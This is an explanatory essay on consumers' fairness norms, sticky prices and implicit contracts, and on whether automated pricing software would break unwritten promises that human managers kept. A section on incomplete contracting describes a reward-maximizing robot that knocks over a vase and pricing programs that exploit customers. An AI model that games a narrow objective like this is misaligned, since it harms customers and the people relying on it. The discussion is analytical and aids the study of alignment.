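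Of the cases in the table, respondents condemned the landlord with the captive tenant most strongly. He based the rent on what he had learned about one tenant's dependence on him, which Kahneman and colleagues found people regard as exceptionally offensive. The size of a firm's gain mattered much less to them. When a grocery chain charged more in the one town where it had no competitor, about three-quarters of respondents objected to an extra 5 percent, and the answers barely changed when the figure was 10 or 15 percent.

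Most people also disapproved of auctions, including one in which four qualified candidates bid for a job by naming the lowest salary they would take. They seem to object to the firm's gain. When the interviewer added that the money from a doll auction would go to the children's charity UNICEF, the share calling the auction unfair fell from 74 to 21 percent. People do accept market prices for houses, paintings and shares, perhaps because a buyer who pays more can also resell for more.

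### The same money in a different form

People judge gains and losses from a starting point, so the way a firm presents its terms can affect whether they seem fair. When a car dealer with a two-month waiting list starts charging $200 above the list price, 71 percent of respondents call it unfair. Only 42 percent do when the dealer had been selling at $200 below the list price and now charges the full list price. The customer loses $200 in both cases, but the second dealer seems to be withdrawing a favor.

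Wages follow the same pattern. Of the people asked about a 10 percent wage cut at a company whose business had stopped growing, 61 percent called it unfair. Only 20 percent objected when the company instead canceled a customary 10 percent bonus. Inflation can also make a cut seem fairer. With no inflation, 62 percent called a 7 percent wage cut unfair. Only 22 percent said the same of a 5 percent raise with 12 percent inflation, which reduces what the pay will buy by nearly as much.

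A breach is hard to define because two firms can take the same amount from the same people, and the public will condemn only one of them. Kahneman and colleagues predicted from this that firms would lower prices through temporary discounts rather than by cutting the list price, because they can end a discount without much resentment.

### How well the pattern holds up

Many people think it unfair to raise prices when demand rises, even if the demand doesn't come from a hardship such as a snowstorm, though more object when it does. *Pricing under Fairness Concerns* (Eyster, Madarász and Michaillat, 2019) reports the results of a 1995 study by Sarah Maxwell of 72 students in Florida. In that study, 86 percent thought a price increase unfair when hardship had raised demand, and 69 percent thought so when demand had risen for an ordinary reason. Surveys in Switzerland, Germany, Russia, the United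 States and the Netherlands have also found that people dislike increases that only widen the seller's margin.

The weakest part of dual entitlement is its claim that people consider it fair for a firm to keep cost savings. In a 1991 study, 189 American business students considered a department store that normally sold rugs at double their cost, so a $100 rug sold for $200. When exchange rates raised the cost to $120, the store charged $220. The cost then fell back to $100. On a scale from −3 to +3, the students rated returning to $200 at +2.3 and staying at $220 at −0.4. James Konow asked what price would be fair after a factory that sold a table for $150 found a way to save $20 on materials. The average answer was $138.

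The rug story may have a different reference transaction from the table story. Its customers had accepted $220 only because of a cost that had since gone away, so $200 could still have seemed the normal price. Kahneman and colleagues expected disputes in which people agree on the rule but disagree about a case because they have different starting prices in mind.

### What firms tell economists

In *On Sticky Prices*, Blinder (1994) reported face-to-face interviews that he and his graduate students held with 200 American firms. About half of the firms changed their main prices once a year or less. Before mentioning any theory, the interviewers asked why the firm did not change prices more often. The most common answer, given by 41 firms, was that doing so would antagonize customers or cause them difficulties. The interviewers then described twelve economic theories in plain English. About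 half of the firms rated implicit contracts a moderately or very important reason for their own slowness to change prices, which ranked the theory fourth. The top-ranked reason was the fear of raising prices before rivals did. This may partly be a fear of looking unfair, since Kahneman and colleagues found that people object less to an unjustified increase when competitors have raised their prices first.

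Economists repeated the exercise elsewhere, and Eyster and colleagues compared the results of 14 national surveys covering more than 12,000 firms. Implicit contracts had the best average rank of any explanation for steady prices. The expense of changing a price, an explanation popular with economic theorists, ranked around ninth. Seven of the surveys, covering about 9,500 firms, took place in the euro area in 2004. Firms in Austria, Belgium, Portugal and Spain ranked implicit contracts first, while French firms ranked them fourth. *How do UK companies set prices?*, a Bank of England survey, reports that the overwhelming majority of British companies would rather add overtime and capacity in a boom than change their prices.

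Managers also describe something close to dual entitlement. In the full study Blinder's team published in 1998, 64 percent of firms said customers do not tolerate price increases when demand rises, while 71 percent said customers tolerate them when costs rise.

Firms' reported behavior fits less well. They waited an average of 2.9 months to raise prices after a significant increase in demand and 2.8 months after a significant increase in costs, and Blinder concluded that there was no evidence of a faster response to costs. The averages may miss a difference because they leave out firms that answered "never happens" (52 for demand and 23 for costs), some of which may have meant that higher demand never leads them to raise prices. The averages also measure how soon firms act, not how much of the change they pass on. The predicted asymmetry between rising and falling costs did appear but was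 small, with firms taking about half a month longer to cut prices after costs fell than to raise them after costs rose.

*Why Do Supply Disruptions Lead to Inflation (While Demand Booms Do Not)?* (Kohler, L'Huillier and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent survey of 208 German hairdressers. It was conducted in March and April 2021, just after a lockdown that had closed salons for more than two months. Demand for haircuts had jumped, and new hygiene rules made each one more expensive to provide. About two-thirds of the salons raised the price of a man's haircut. Of those, 68 percent said that hygiene costs had played a big role, and only 11 percent said that demand had. To handle the rush, 71 percent of the salons extended their opening hours, and 59 percent of the salons gave regular customers priority when they had to ration appointments.

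The owners' answers seem to reflect what their salons did, not just a preference for giving a respectable reason. The few who said demand had played a big role had raised prices by a median of 10.4 percent, compared with 6.8 percent for those who said it had played none. Salons whose owners thought customers understood the reasons for price increases were also 26 percentage points more likely to have raised their prices.

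Truman Bewley conducted the fullest interviews on wages. During the recession of the early 1990s, he talked with more than 300 managers, union leaders and others in the northeastern United States, and he published the results in 1999 as *Why Wages Don't Fall During a Recession*. Employers told him that they avoided pay cuts mainly because cuts would damage morale. They generally preferred layoffs because the angriest people would then be gone from the workplace. As in the Canadian survey, workers were more willing to accept a cut that was plainly needed to save the firm.

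Many employers Bewley interviewed disagreed with the survey about newcomers, saying they could not hire new people at lower pay than existing staff because the newcomers would find out and resent it. The photocopying shop in the survey had only one employee, so her replacement had no colleague to compare pay with. In a larger workplace, a colleague's wage can become the reference transaction.

None of this confirms Azariadis and Baily's implicit contract theory, which holds that employers keep wages steady as a form of insurance for workers. When Blinder and his student Don Choi described the theory to a small sample of personnel managers, about half found it plausible or relevant, according to *Why Study Price Stickiness?*. Employers may keep wages steady because workers would resent a cut, without intending to insure them.

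### Guessing the markup

Customers can rarely see a firm's costs, so when a price rises they have to guess whether costs rose or the firm is taking more profit. In Eyster and colleagues' model of this guess, buyers dislike paying a price that seems too far above cost, and they enjoy the product less if they do.

Suppose that customers believe a $3 loaf costs the baker $2 to make, a markup of 50 percent, which they consider normal. Flour becomes more expensive, and the baker's cost and price both go up by 10 percent. At the normal markup, the new price of $3.30 would imply a cost of $2.20. But the customers hold on to part of their old belief:

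perceived cost = (old belief)^γ × (cost implied by the normal markup)^(1−γ)

γ, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly customers hold on to their old estimate of the baker's cost. At γ = 0.5, they estimate the cost at the square root of 2 × 2.20, or about $2.10. They conclude that the markup has risen to 57 percent and that the baker is taking advantage of them, although his markup has not changed.

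The baker expects this reaction, and it changes the price he should choose. Without any concern for fairness, let a 1 percent price increase reduce his sales by ε percent. With it, the reduction is

E = ε + (ε − 1) × γ × φ

where φ measures how sharply a higher perceived markup spoils customers' enjoyment. The more they already suspect him, the larger φ becomes, so his customers are more sensitive to price at $3.30 than at $3. He therefore raises the price by less than 10 percent and accepts a thinner margin. If ε is 3 and each extra 10 points of perceived markup takes 10 percent off the value of a loaf, he will raise it by about 9 percent.

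Measured pass-through is much lower. Eyster and colleagues average four studies of manufacturers in Sweden, India, Mexico and the United States and find that prices rise about 4 percent when costs rise 10 percent. The model matches this figure only if the market is less competitive and resentment is stronger than in the bakery example. Other factors probably also contribute to sticky prices.

The result depends on customers misjudging the baker's costs. If they could see those costs, or deduced them correctly from the price, he would pass on the full 10 percent even though they cared just as much about fairness. Several laboratory experiments have found that prices adjust more after a change in costs when buyers can observe the change. Sellers therefore have a reason to explain their costs, and the French bakers' union publishes a detailed breakdown of what goes into the price of bread. Eyster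 and colleagues interviewed 31 French bakers in 2007. The bakers raised prices when flour, utilities or wages went up, but refused to do so at weekends, in the tourist season or when a competitor was on holiday.

The model also helps explain why firms can often keep their savings. If the cost of flour falls and the loaf stays at $3, customers see no change and suspect nothing. An interviewer told the people who judged the table factory about its saving, but real customers seldom hear about a firm's savings.

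Kohler and colleagues explain the preference for cost-based increases without appealing to fairness. In their model, customers do not know whether demand is high throughout the economy, and they would spend more if they believed it was. Every firm would therefore like to charge the high-demand price even in ordinary times, so customers have good reason to resist it. An increase based on costs is more believable, because a firm whose costs had not risen would lose profit by charging the high-cost price. Both this theory and the fairness theory could explain the hairdressers' behavior. Kohler and colleagues' theory explains the snow shovel answers less well, since everyone who answered that question knew why demand had gone up.

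### What disapproval costs a firm

People can call a price unfair in a telephone survey without giving anything up, so the 82 percent who condemned the hardware store might still have bought the shovel. Kahneman and colleagues also asked people whether they would go to a drugstore five minutes farther away if the nearer one raised its prices while a competitor was temporarily closed, and 68 percent said yes. Those answers were also hypothetical, but some of their experiments used real money. Participants could split $10 evenly with a stranger who had treated someone else fairly or split $12 evenly with one who had not. About three-quarters gave up the extra dollar to avoid the unfair stranger.

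When leaving is more trouble, customers' opinions of a price can fail to predict whether they plan to leave. Urbany, Madden and Dickson (1989), in *All's not fair in pricing*, asked bank customers about a new fee at cash machines. As dual entitlement predicts, more people thought the fee fair when the bank could point to higher costs. But their opinions of its fairness were not significantly related to whether they planned to switch banks. Many who thought the fee unfair would stay because moving an account was a nuisance, and others would leave despite thinking it fair because the charges would add up. Eyster and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that resentment does drive customers away, since 52 percent of those who thought the fee unfair were likely to switch, against 35 percent of the rest. With only 40 people in the survey, that gap could easily be due to chance.

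*Price Stickiness and Customer Antagonism* (Anderson and Simester, 2010) provides the best evidence that antagonizing customers costs a firm money. It reports a randomized experiment that followed more than 50,000 customers of a retailer for 28 months. Customers who bought a product and later saw the retailer selling it for less bought less from the retailer afterwards, including other products, and many stopped buying altogether. The most valuable customers, who had bought most recently and at the highest prices, reacted most strongly, and average revenue from them fell by over $90. The retailer lost about $155,000 in profit, and the result held at a second firm selling a different kind of product.

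The experiment shows that customers can punish a firm for a long time over its prices. It does not quite test dual entitlement, because nobody's price went up. These customers had paid a price they accepted, but a lower price later made it look like a bad deal. If an ordinary markdown can cause that much resentment, a firm that changes its prices often may antagonize people both when it raises prices and when it lowers them.

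Customers also compare themselves with one another. *Behavioral reactions to price discrimination* reports a laboratory experiment in which buyers were less likely to buy when the price was higher than another customer's and more likely to buy when it was lower. This held whether or not the price was below the most they were willing to pay. Sellers seemed to anticipate this reaction, since they avoided charging different prices when everyone could see the prices. In these experiments and in the retailer's, people reacted to comparisons they could make, so a firm that hides its other prices may avoid the reaction without treating anyone better.

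### Getting used to it

Standards of fairness also change. Kahneman and colleagues wrote that people judge fairness against a reference transaction because it is normal, not necessarily because it is just. They thought that people come to accept almost any stable arrangement, so terms that seem unfair at first can become the standard for judging later ones. For example, they suggested that charging more than the list price for a popular car might spread slowly until nobody minded.

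In *What Makes a Price Fair?*, Herz and Taubinsky (2018) produced this kind of change in a laboratory. In the main experiment, a "proposer" offered a "responder" a share of 100 chips, and if the responder refused, neither got anything. For the first 15 rounds, some responders had two proposers competing for them and got generous offers, while others competed with a second responder and got poor ones. Everyone then played 15 more rounds in pairs without competition, and each responder named the smallest offer he would accept.

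Responders used to generous offers at first demanded 36 percent more than those used to poor ones, although both groups were now playing the same game. About half of the gap remained after 15 rounds. Herz and Taubinsky ran two further versions and concluded that at least half of this difference came from the offers people saw, and the rest from what they had earned themselves. What other customers pay can therefore shape a person's idea of a fair price, even if she has never paid that price herself.

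Real shoppers also get used to higher prices. In *Reference-Dependent Pricing*, Xu (2026) randomly assigned more than 800 vending machines to have their prices kept the same or raised by 3 or 6 percent for several months. Fewer customers came immediately after an increase, but the numbers recovered over the following months. Xu then set discounts so that every machine charged the same. Customers who had got used to prices 10 percent higher brought in 1 to 3 percent more revenue, presumably because the same price looked better to them. The experiment measured purchases, not opinions about fairness, and the price increases were small.

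This kind of adaptation weakens the threat of punishment that keeps a firm honest. The oil dealer found cheating worthwhile once his customers' memories were short, and a customer who comes to see the new price as normal has in effect forgiven him. A firm might avoid punishment for a large price increase by spreading it over ten small ones. Adaptation also works against firms, because people come to feel entitled to generous terms, and after a long run of discounts the regular price looks like an increase. It is less clear what people get used to when a price keeps changing. They might accept constant change as normal, or go on judging each price by the lowest they remember.

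### Blaming a person or a machine

People care how an outcome came about as well as what they get. In a 1995 study, Sally Blount had people play a game in which they could accept or refuse a proposed division of money. They were willing to accept less if they believed a random device had chosen the division than if they believed the other player, who stood to gain from it, had chosen it. Gary Charness reported a similar pattern in a laboratory labor market in 2004. Workers responded to a low wage with less effort when the employer had set it than when chance or an outsider had.

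A pricing program differs somewhat from a random device because a firm chose it and keeps the money. Under dual entitlement, a price increase is unfair if the firm gains at the customer's expense, whether a person or a program sets the price. The UNICEF version of the doll auction suggests that people care a lot about where the money goes.

Even so, some recent studies have found that people are more forgiving of software than of human managers. In *Demographic Pricing in the Digital Age*, Nofar Duani, Alixandra Barasch and Vicki Morwitz examined prices that depend on characteristics such as a customer's age or gender. In one of their studies, described in the University of Colorado Boulder's *Consumers are more tolerant when algorithms drive price discrimination* (2024), more than 350 people imagined shopping for insurance and learning that the insurer priced in this way. Those who read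 that an algorithm set the prices thought them fairer and were more willing to buy than those who read that a sales manager did. People felt less judged by an algorithm and thought its decisions less exploitative.

The advantage of having software set prices shrank when prices varied with time instead of with the customer, according to Columbia Business School, where Morwitz teaches. That makes sense if software helps mainly because customers don't feel that a person is judging them, since a price that is the same for everyone at a given moment doesn't feel personal anyway. Software would then do more for a firm that personalizes its prices than for one that raises them for everyone at busy times. But according to CUHK Business School in Hong Kong, Professor Choi and co-authors looked at nearly 900 tweets about hotels and tourism and found that people generally viewed dynamic pricing more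 favorably when an algorithm was behind it. People thought the algorithm was unbiased and not trying to take advantage of them.

Mamen and Hem (2025), in *Exploring Consumer Perceptions of Fairness in Human-Developed vs. AI-Based Pricing Algorithms*, surveyed 600 fans of English Premier League football about dynamic pricing. The fans rated algorithms designed by people as significantly fairer than ones driven by AI, apparently because the AI seemed less transparent. People may trust pricing software more when they imagine it following a fixed rule than when they cannot tell what the rule is.

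The insurance study compared a manager with an algorithm using the same controversial method, so a better score for the algorithm does not mean that people thought it fair to charge by age or gender. Participants also imagined buying from an insurer they had no history with. A customer of ten years whose premium is raised by a program can compare the increase with her old premium, which serves as a reference transaction, and can blame whoever decided to use the program.

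## Why might a program break an agreement that a manager kept?

Suppose the oil dealer uses a program to set prices that maximize profit. In the January shortage, the program faces the same choice he did. Raising the price would gain 20 now but lose 36 later, so a program with both figures would leave the price alone. It could still break the promise if it underestimated the loss. Even with perfect information, it could break the promise if the software had made the loss smaller, or if the dealer had kept his word partly out of decency, which is not part of the program's goal.

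### Losses that arrive after the test ends

Online firms often choose a price or a design by running an A/B test, in which randomly chosen groups of customers see different versions and the firm compares the results. Many tests last only days or weeks, so a program that learns from them doesn't count customers who leave after the test ends.

Even a far longer test could mislead the dealer's program. Suppose it follows his customers for four years after the shortage. Their distrust costs him 4 a year, so the loss it can see is

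4 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + 0.9⁴) = 12.4

That is less than the temptation of 20, so the breach looks profitable. The other 23.6 comes after the test ends. The program would need eight years of data before the breach looked like a mistake.

Pandora, an American internet radio service, ran an unusually long test of this kind. From June 2014 to April 2016, it varied the number of ads that listeners heard in exchange for free music. Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, analyzed the results for almost 35 million people, each of whom stayed in the same group for all 21 months. The lightest group heard about 2.7 ads an hour and the heaviest about 5.0. At first, 1 percent more ads reduced listening by about 0.02 percent. The effect grew for 12 to 15 months and ended at about 0.07 percent, so a test of a month or two could have understated it by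 a factor of three. Most of the lost hours came from people who listened on fewer days or stopped listening, while sessions got only slightly shorter. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues*, which reports a later Pandora experiment with more than seven million listeners, also found that listening took over a year to settle.

But an estimate can be wrong by a factor of three and still lead to the right decision. One more ad an hour was an increase of about 28 percent, and in the long run it reduced listening on Pandora by about 2 percent, so the company would still have played about 25 percent more ads in total. Facebook's users seem similarly tolerant. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) gave 1,810 of them a browser extension, and hiding 82 percent of the ads increased time on the platform by only 6 percent.

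Short tests also agree with longer ones most of the time. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a review of industry practice, reports that Netflix would have made the same launch decision after two weeks as after two months in 95 percent of 200 tests. But two months is still much shorter than the year Pandora's listeners took to react. The review also lists some exceptions, in which a change that helps at first does harm later. They include the cases most like a breach: certain pricing experiments and "hyper monetization" in games, where a company gets more money out of players, who then leave.

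An A/B test of any length can also miss a loss of trust if customers talk to each other. If the dealer overcharges half of his customers and they complain to their neighbors in the other half, both halves may start comparing prices. The test measures only the difference between the halves, so a loss of trust shared by both would not show up as an effect of the higher price.

Some errors favor customers instead. A seller may test two prices by switching back and forth between them. According to *Switchback Price Experiments with Forward-Looking Demand* (2024), customers who expect this may wait for the lower price. The waiting makes them look more sensitive to price than they are, so the seller might cut a price it should have raised. Testing three prices instead of two can eliminate this bias.

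### Prices that are hard to compare

The dealer used to post one price on a board outside his yard. Suppose the program instead sends each household its own quote, and customers who get a bad one notice only half the time. The expected loss from a breach falls from 36 to 18, which is less than 20. With these figures, the promise holds only if customers have at least a 56 percent chance of noticing a breach.

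Breaking the agreement is profitable in this case, and a longer test would confirm it, so the program has not made the kind of mistake that short tests cause. Klein and Leffler assume that every customer learns of any cheating, but here even a household that notices a price increase may attribute it to the market.

The program could also use customer records to identify which households to exploit. The dealer's discount factor of 0.9 reflects the average chance that a household will still be buying oil next year. For households with an even chance of leaving, the discount factor is about 0.48, and the relationship value on the same scale is only 3.6. The dealer might have exploited these households too if he had known who they were.

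*When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a formal model. In the model, a firm whose objective never changes avoids overcharging a customer while their relationship is long and valuable, but may overcharge when the relationship is about to end or when trust is unlikely to recover anyway. Frequent buyers are safer because the firm risks losing more future purchases, while its gain from overcharging them once is no larger. Under this model, occasional customers and those about to leave are most at risk.

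Software can also help customers compare prices. Price trackers show a product's past prices, which makes a sudden increase easier to spot, but a public price history is little help to a customer whose price is set individually.

### Accidental restraint

To change the price of her shovels, the hardware store owner would have had to relabel them on the busiest morning of the winter. Software can change prices with almost no effort, so a firm that kept them steady partly because changing them was a nuisance loses that reason. This probably matters less than it seems, since firms in the national surveys ranked the cost of changing prices well below implicit contracts as a reason for keeping them steady.

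Losing the judgment of staff may matter more. A clerk who has served the same people for years can waive a fee, warn the owner that customers will resent an increase, or quietly ignore an instruction. *Coasean Compression*, an essay on what gets lost when markets grow, gives the example of a neighborhood pub. The owner risks his personal reputation if he lets the pub decline, while nobody in a chain with rotating staff and anonymous customers faces that risk. The essay argues this without data on pubs. Central pricing software could bring the same anonymity to a shop whose staff still know their customers, if it takes away the staff's power to do anything for them.

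Staff who can make exceptions for regulars can also favor their friends or cheat strangers. A program that applies the same rule to everyone prevents both.

### The term that nobody wrote down

A firm cannot tell a program to respect an understanding that the firm has never put into words. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare this with a problem in contract law. Contracts are nearly always incomplete, since nobody can foresee every situation and spelling out even the foreseeable ones costs too much. Reward functions, the formulas that score outcomes for a learning system, are nearly always incomplete for the same reasons.

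In an example from work on AI safety, a robot earns a reward for every box it carries across a room. When a vase is in its path, the robot knocks it over because the reward function doesn't mention vases. A person hired on the same terms would walk around the vase, although her contract doesn't mention vases either. She knows that her employer could charge her for the damage or fire her, and she would feel bad about breaking the vase. Courts and customs add an implied term to her contract, and she can work out what it is when she sees the vase.

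A new manager would probably learn of the firm's unwritten promise not to exploit a shortage within a week, from a colleague or an angry customer. A pricing program that knows only sales, costs and rivals' prices can learn of the promise only by breaking it and observing what happens to sales. If the test is short, it may miss sales that the firm loses later.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss one partial remedy, which economists call selling the firm to the agent. An agent who owns the business bears all the consequences of his decisions, so he has reason to care about things the contract leaves out. For a program, this would mean rewarding it for the firm's wider results as well as its own task. A system that labels photographs on a social network, for instance, might also be rewarded for the network's size and advertising revenue and penalized for bad publicity. This helps with any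 promise whose breach eventually costs the firm money, but not with promises that the old manager kept at a loss.

They suspect that a lasting solution will have to let AI systems consult human norms as the box carrier does, because no one can write a complete list of norms, just as no one can write a complete contract. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) makes a similar argument about language models. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) applies the argument to relational contracts, which work partly because people fill the gaps with shared norms, whereas developers typically train AI agents on narrow goals such as the number of customers served. A language-model agent has at least been trained on a great deal of text about what people consider fair, though that doesn't guarantee it will act accordingly.

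People given a narrow goal also break unwritten agreements. *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, a 1993 working paper by Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, describes how the retailer Sears paid its car mechanics based on the profit from repairs that customers authorized. Mechanics talked customers into repairs they didn't need, and California officials prepared to close Sears's entire repair business in the state before the company dropped the scheme in 1992. At Dun & Bradstreet, which sold credit reports, salespeople earned a commission only if a customer bought a larger subscription than the year before. By 1989 the company faced lawsuits alleging that salespeople had overstated customers' past use to sell them larger subscriptions.

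The measure was flawed, and the flaw showed even without software. But some of the mechanics presumably refused to recommend pointless repairs, whereas a program would have optimized for the same measure in every shop.

### New owners and old promises

In the 1980s, investors bought many American companies against their managers' wishes, and those companies' share prices usually jumped. Economists such as Michael Jensen saw the jump as proof that the new owners would run the companies better. Shleifer and Summers (1988), in *Breach of Trust in Hostile Takeovers*, argued that much of the jump could instead come from breaking implicit contracts with workers and suppliers.

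In their account, a company benefits from being able to make unwritten long-term promises. Workers will learn a job, and suppliers will buy special equipment, if they trust the company to reward them later. Once they have done so, the company can profit by firing the workers or squeezing the supplier. Shareholders therefore benefit from appointing managers who would refuse to do this. A family that owns a firm might bring up its children to look after the staff, or a board might promote someone whose future subordinates have helped him for 20 or 30 years. People believe these managers because they keep promises even when it costs the shareholders money.

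A hostile buyer removes such managers and collects the gains they had passed up. These gains can be large because a typical firm's wage bill is much bigger than its profit. Shleifer and Summers imagine a firm with sales of $100 a year that pays $70 in wages and $20 for materials. Its profit is $10, and the firm is worth $100 if its cost of capital is 10 percent. A lasting wage cut of 5 percent would add $3.50 a year to profit and $35 to the firm's value. They estimate that a buyer would gain less, about 25 percent, by stopping managers from wasting half of the profit on projects worth only half their cost.

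No one can tell from the rise in the share price where the gain came from. In two of Shleifer and Summers's scenarios, the shares rise by 25 percent. In one, the buyer lays off workers who immediately find equally good jobs elsewhere, and society is better off. In the other, he dismisses senior staff whom the old managers had promised jobs for life and closes factories on which whole towns depend. Shleifer and Summers tentatively suggest that the second buyer also harms companies he doesn't own, because their workers see what happened and become less loyal. Their wage example is arithmetic about a made-up firm, so it shows only that breaches could explain the gains.

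New software resembles a new owner in some ways. It had no part in the old promises, and it may take over decisions from someone who has spent 20 years among the people who rely on those promises. If revenue jumps after a firm installs the software, the gain may come from cutting waste or from breaking an unwritten agreement.

Automated pricing is less like a takeover in who gains and who loses. A landlord who installs rent-setting software still owns the building and still loses money if good tenants leave. He can also set the software to spare them, whereas a displaced manager has no such control over a corporate raider. The comparison fits better when an outside vendor or a newly hired executive brings in the software and gets credit for the first year's revenue, because the losses may come after they have moved on. Software may be worse than a takeover in one respect, because customers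 may not know that a program has replaced the manager they trusted, while workers usually know when their company has been sold and can become more careful.

Shleifer and Summers's argument also implies that even a program with perfect foresight would break some promises that people keep. Suppose the dealer's town is switching to gas, which lowers his discount factor to 0.8 and the value of the relationship to 16. A program that maximizes profit would now take the 20, but the kind of manager Shleifer and Summers describe would not. Customers who know this about him have reason to trust him from the start. If they understood the change, the firm could lose by replacing him with a perfect profit maximizer.

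### When better measurement helps

Software also measures things that firms used to judge informally, such as how many calls a worker handles or how customers respond to a price. In Baker, Gibbons and Murphy's model, better measurement can either support or destroy an unwritten agreement.

In the model, a worker and her employer can both see how much she contributes, but no court could verify it. He can promise her an unwritten bonus for it. He can also write a contract that pays for something measurable, such as the number of sales, which tracks her contribution imperfectly. If he withholds the unwritten bonus, she will from then on work for him only under a written contract, provided one is worth having.

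The table uses their formulas and illustrative values, including an interest rate of 8 percent. Each figure in the first and last columns is a share of the greatest possible gain from the worker's effort. The ideal bonus pays her the full value of her contribution.

| Gain from the written contract alone | Largest believable unwritten bonus, as a share of the ideal | Gain with both |
|---|---|---|
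| 0% | 69% | 91% |
| 24% | 74% | 95% |
| 40% | 40% | 78% |
| 52% | None | 52% |

When the measure's quality is 24 percent or lower, the written contract would not be profitable by itself, so a breach would end the relationship. In this range, a better measure lets the employer promise a larger bonus. Above 24 percent, he could break his promise and continue with the written contract, so a better measure makes his promise less believable. At 52 percent, no unwritten bonus is believable, and the improvement has reduced the total gain by almost half. The measure would have to be nearly perfect, at about 95 percent, to make up for that loss.

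The exact thresholds depend on the chosen values, but the oil dealer is in a similar position. A program that let him earn 8 a year from customers who don't trust him would halve the relationship value, as the standard contract does. If the program also planned deliveries better, so that he earned 12 instead of 10 from customers who trust him, the value would return to 36. The relationship value falls when software adds more to the profit without trust than to the profit from trust.

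Baker and colleagues also found that an employer may do best to agree on how he will measure performance but leave open exactly how he will reward it, so that a supervisor can correct the result when the measure is misleading. Investment banks, for example, can measure a trader's results every day, yet they pay much of the trader's income as a discretionary bonus. A system that pays strictly by formula rules out this correction, although it also prevents a boss from inventing excuses not to pay.

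### A program that looks further ahead

None of these mechanisms requires a program to be short-sighted, and the managers it replaces may be more so. At the food company Heinz, division managers received a bonus only if earnings had risen since the year before. They produced steady growth by shifting shipment dates and paying for services in advance. A manager may also expect to change jobs before customers react. A program has no career, so if its owner can measure the delayed losses, it can account for them more consistently than a person would.

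A bad search ad can earn Google money today while teaching users to ignore ads in future, which the company's researchers call ads blindness. To measure this effect, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, showed one group of users a new set of ads for months. Each day they also showed the new ads, for that day only, to a fresh group of users who normally saw the old ones. Both groups saw the same ads that day, so any difference in how often they clicked had to come from what they had seen before.

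Users' willingness to click depended on the quality of the ads they had been shown, and it changed gradually before leveling off. Hohnhold and colleagues used these results to predict a change's long-run effect without waiting for it, and they built the prediction into the measure Google used to judge its experiments. In 2011 Google changed its ad-ranking formula to count the long-term effect of showing each ad. It cut the number of ads on smartphones by about half over two years, and reports that both users and the business benefited. A short test might have favored more ads. This is Google's own account of a success, but it describes a firm that gave up immediate revenue because its software had estimated how much it would lose later if ads annoyed users.

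Few firms could copy this. Each of Google's studies usually took about three months, and even Google had very few to learn from. Smaller firms also have too few customers to measure such effects precisely. Pandora found that one extra ad an hour reduced listening by 2.1 percent, with a margin of error of 0.2 points. A margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of people studied, so a firm with a thousandth of Pandora's listeners would have had a margin of about 7 points and could easily have detected no effect. The largest firms can therefore use evidence to decide when to be patient, while a small shop that buys pricing software has to rely on the vendor's judgment or its own.

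Ads also differ from prices because neither company had promised anyone a particular number of them. The experiments show that an optimizing system can take customers' goodwill into account, but not that it would keep an agreement. According to Goli and colleagues, the later Pandora experiment found that the company could earn more from subscriptions, without losing advertising profit, by giving some listeners more ads and others fewer, though this might leave listeners worse off. A program that maximizes long-term profit has an incentive to treat customers well if they would otherwise leave, but that incentive doesn't apply to customers who would stay anyway.

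### Promises written in code

A program can also keep a promise that a person would be tempted to break. In the worse shortage described earlier, the dealer stood to gain 40 by cheating and lose 36, so his customers could not rely on him. If his program contained a fixed limit on the markup, and he could not remove it that January, it would hold the price however tempting it became to raise it. A milder example is the software that kept offering American shippers' loads to their regular carriers even when outside trucks were cheaper.

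In theory, code can even support trust between strangers who will never meet again. Hadfield and Koh point to a result that Moshe Tennenholtz published in 2004 about programs that can read each other's code. Two players each submit a program to play a prisoner's dilemma that they will face only once. One possible program cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and cheats otherwise. If both players submit it, both programs cooperate. Neither player has a reason to switch, because the other's program would then cheat, so the agreement holds without future dealings, reputation or a court.

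Two sides can rely on each other's code only if each can see it and know that it is the code that will run. A household buying oil can't inspect the dealer's program, and the dealer can replace it overnight. Shleifer and Summers thought that shareholders solved a similar problem by entrenching trustworthy managers, so that nobody could easily overrule them when a breach became profitable. The dealer would have to commit himself in a similar way, perhaps by publishing a limit on what he charges and letting an outside auditor check every bill against it. If he also promised a refund for any bill above the limit, customers could take him to court, and the agreement would no longer be unwritten.

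## What happened when firms let prices follow demand?

Dynamic pricing offers the most public evidence on whether software breaks unwritten agreements, because everyone faces the same price and can see it change. Since 1999, several well-known sellers have tried it or said they might. Two backed down before any customer had paid more, while others continued despite loud complaints.

### Two plans that never reached a customer

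In October 1999 Coca-Cola's chairman, Douglas Ivester, told the Brazilian magazine *Veja* that people want a cold drink more in the summer heat, so "it is fair that it should be more expensive." He was referring to a vending machine with a temperature sensor and a chip that would raise the price on hot days. CNNfn's *Coke price rises with heat* (1999) reported that Coca-Cola had tested the machine in Japan, though a company spokesman said the machine had not yet reached any consumer market.

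Buyers were used to paying the same price, about 75 cents a can, whatever the weather. Ivester was proposing to do with drinks what the hardware store in the Canadian survey did with snow shovels. A spokesman for Pepsi, Coca-Cola's main rival, said such machines exploit people who live in warm climates. Coca-Cola soon retreated. According to the South China Morning Post's *Coke left looking dumb over smart-vendor tests*, a Coca-Cola spokesman said the company did not expect price increases "any time soon, if ever", and the company began to describe the technology as a way to keep machines stocked and run promotions. It had also considered cutting prices at quiet times of day, and people might have minded the machine less if they had heard about the discounts first.

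The hamburger chain Wendy's had a similar experience 25 years later. In February 2024 its new chief executive, Kirk Tanner, told investors that the company would spend about $20 million on digital menu boards and could begin testing dynamic pricing as early as 2025. News reports compared the plan to Uber's surge pricing, and Burger King responded by giving away hamburgers. Wendy's then said that it had no plans to raise prices when its restaurants were busiest and that the boards could let it offer discounts at slow times.

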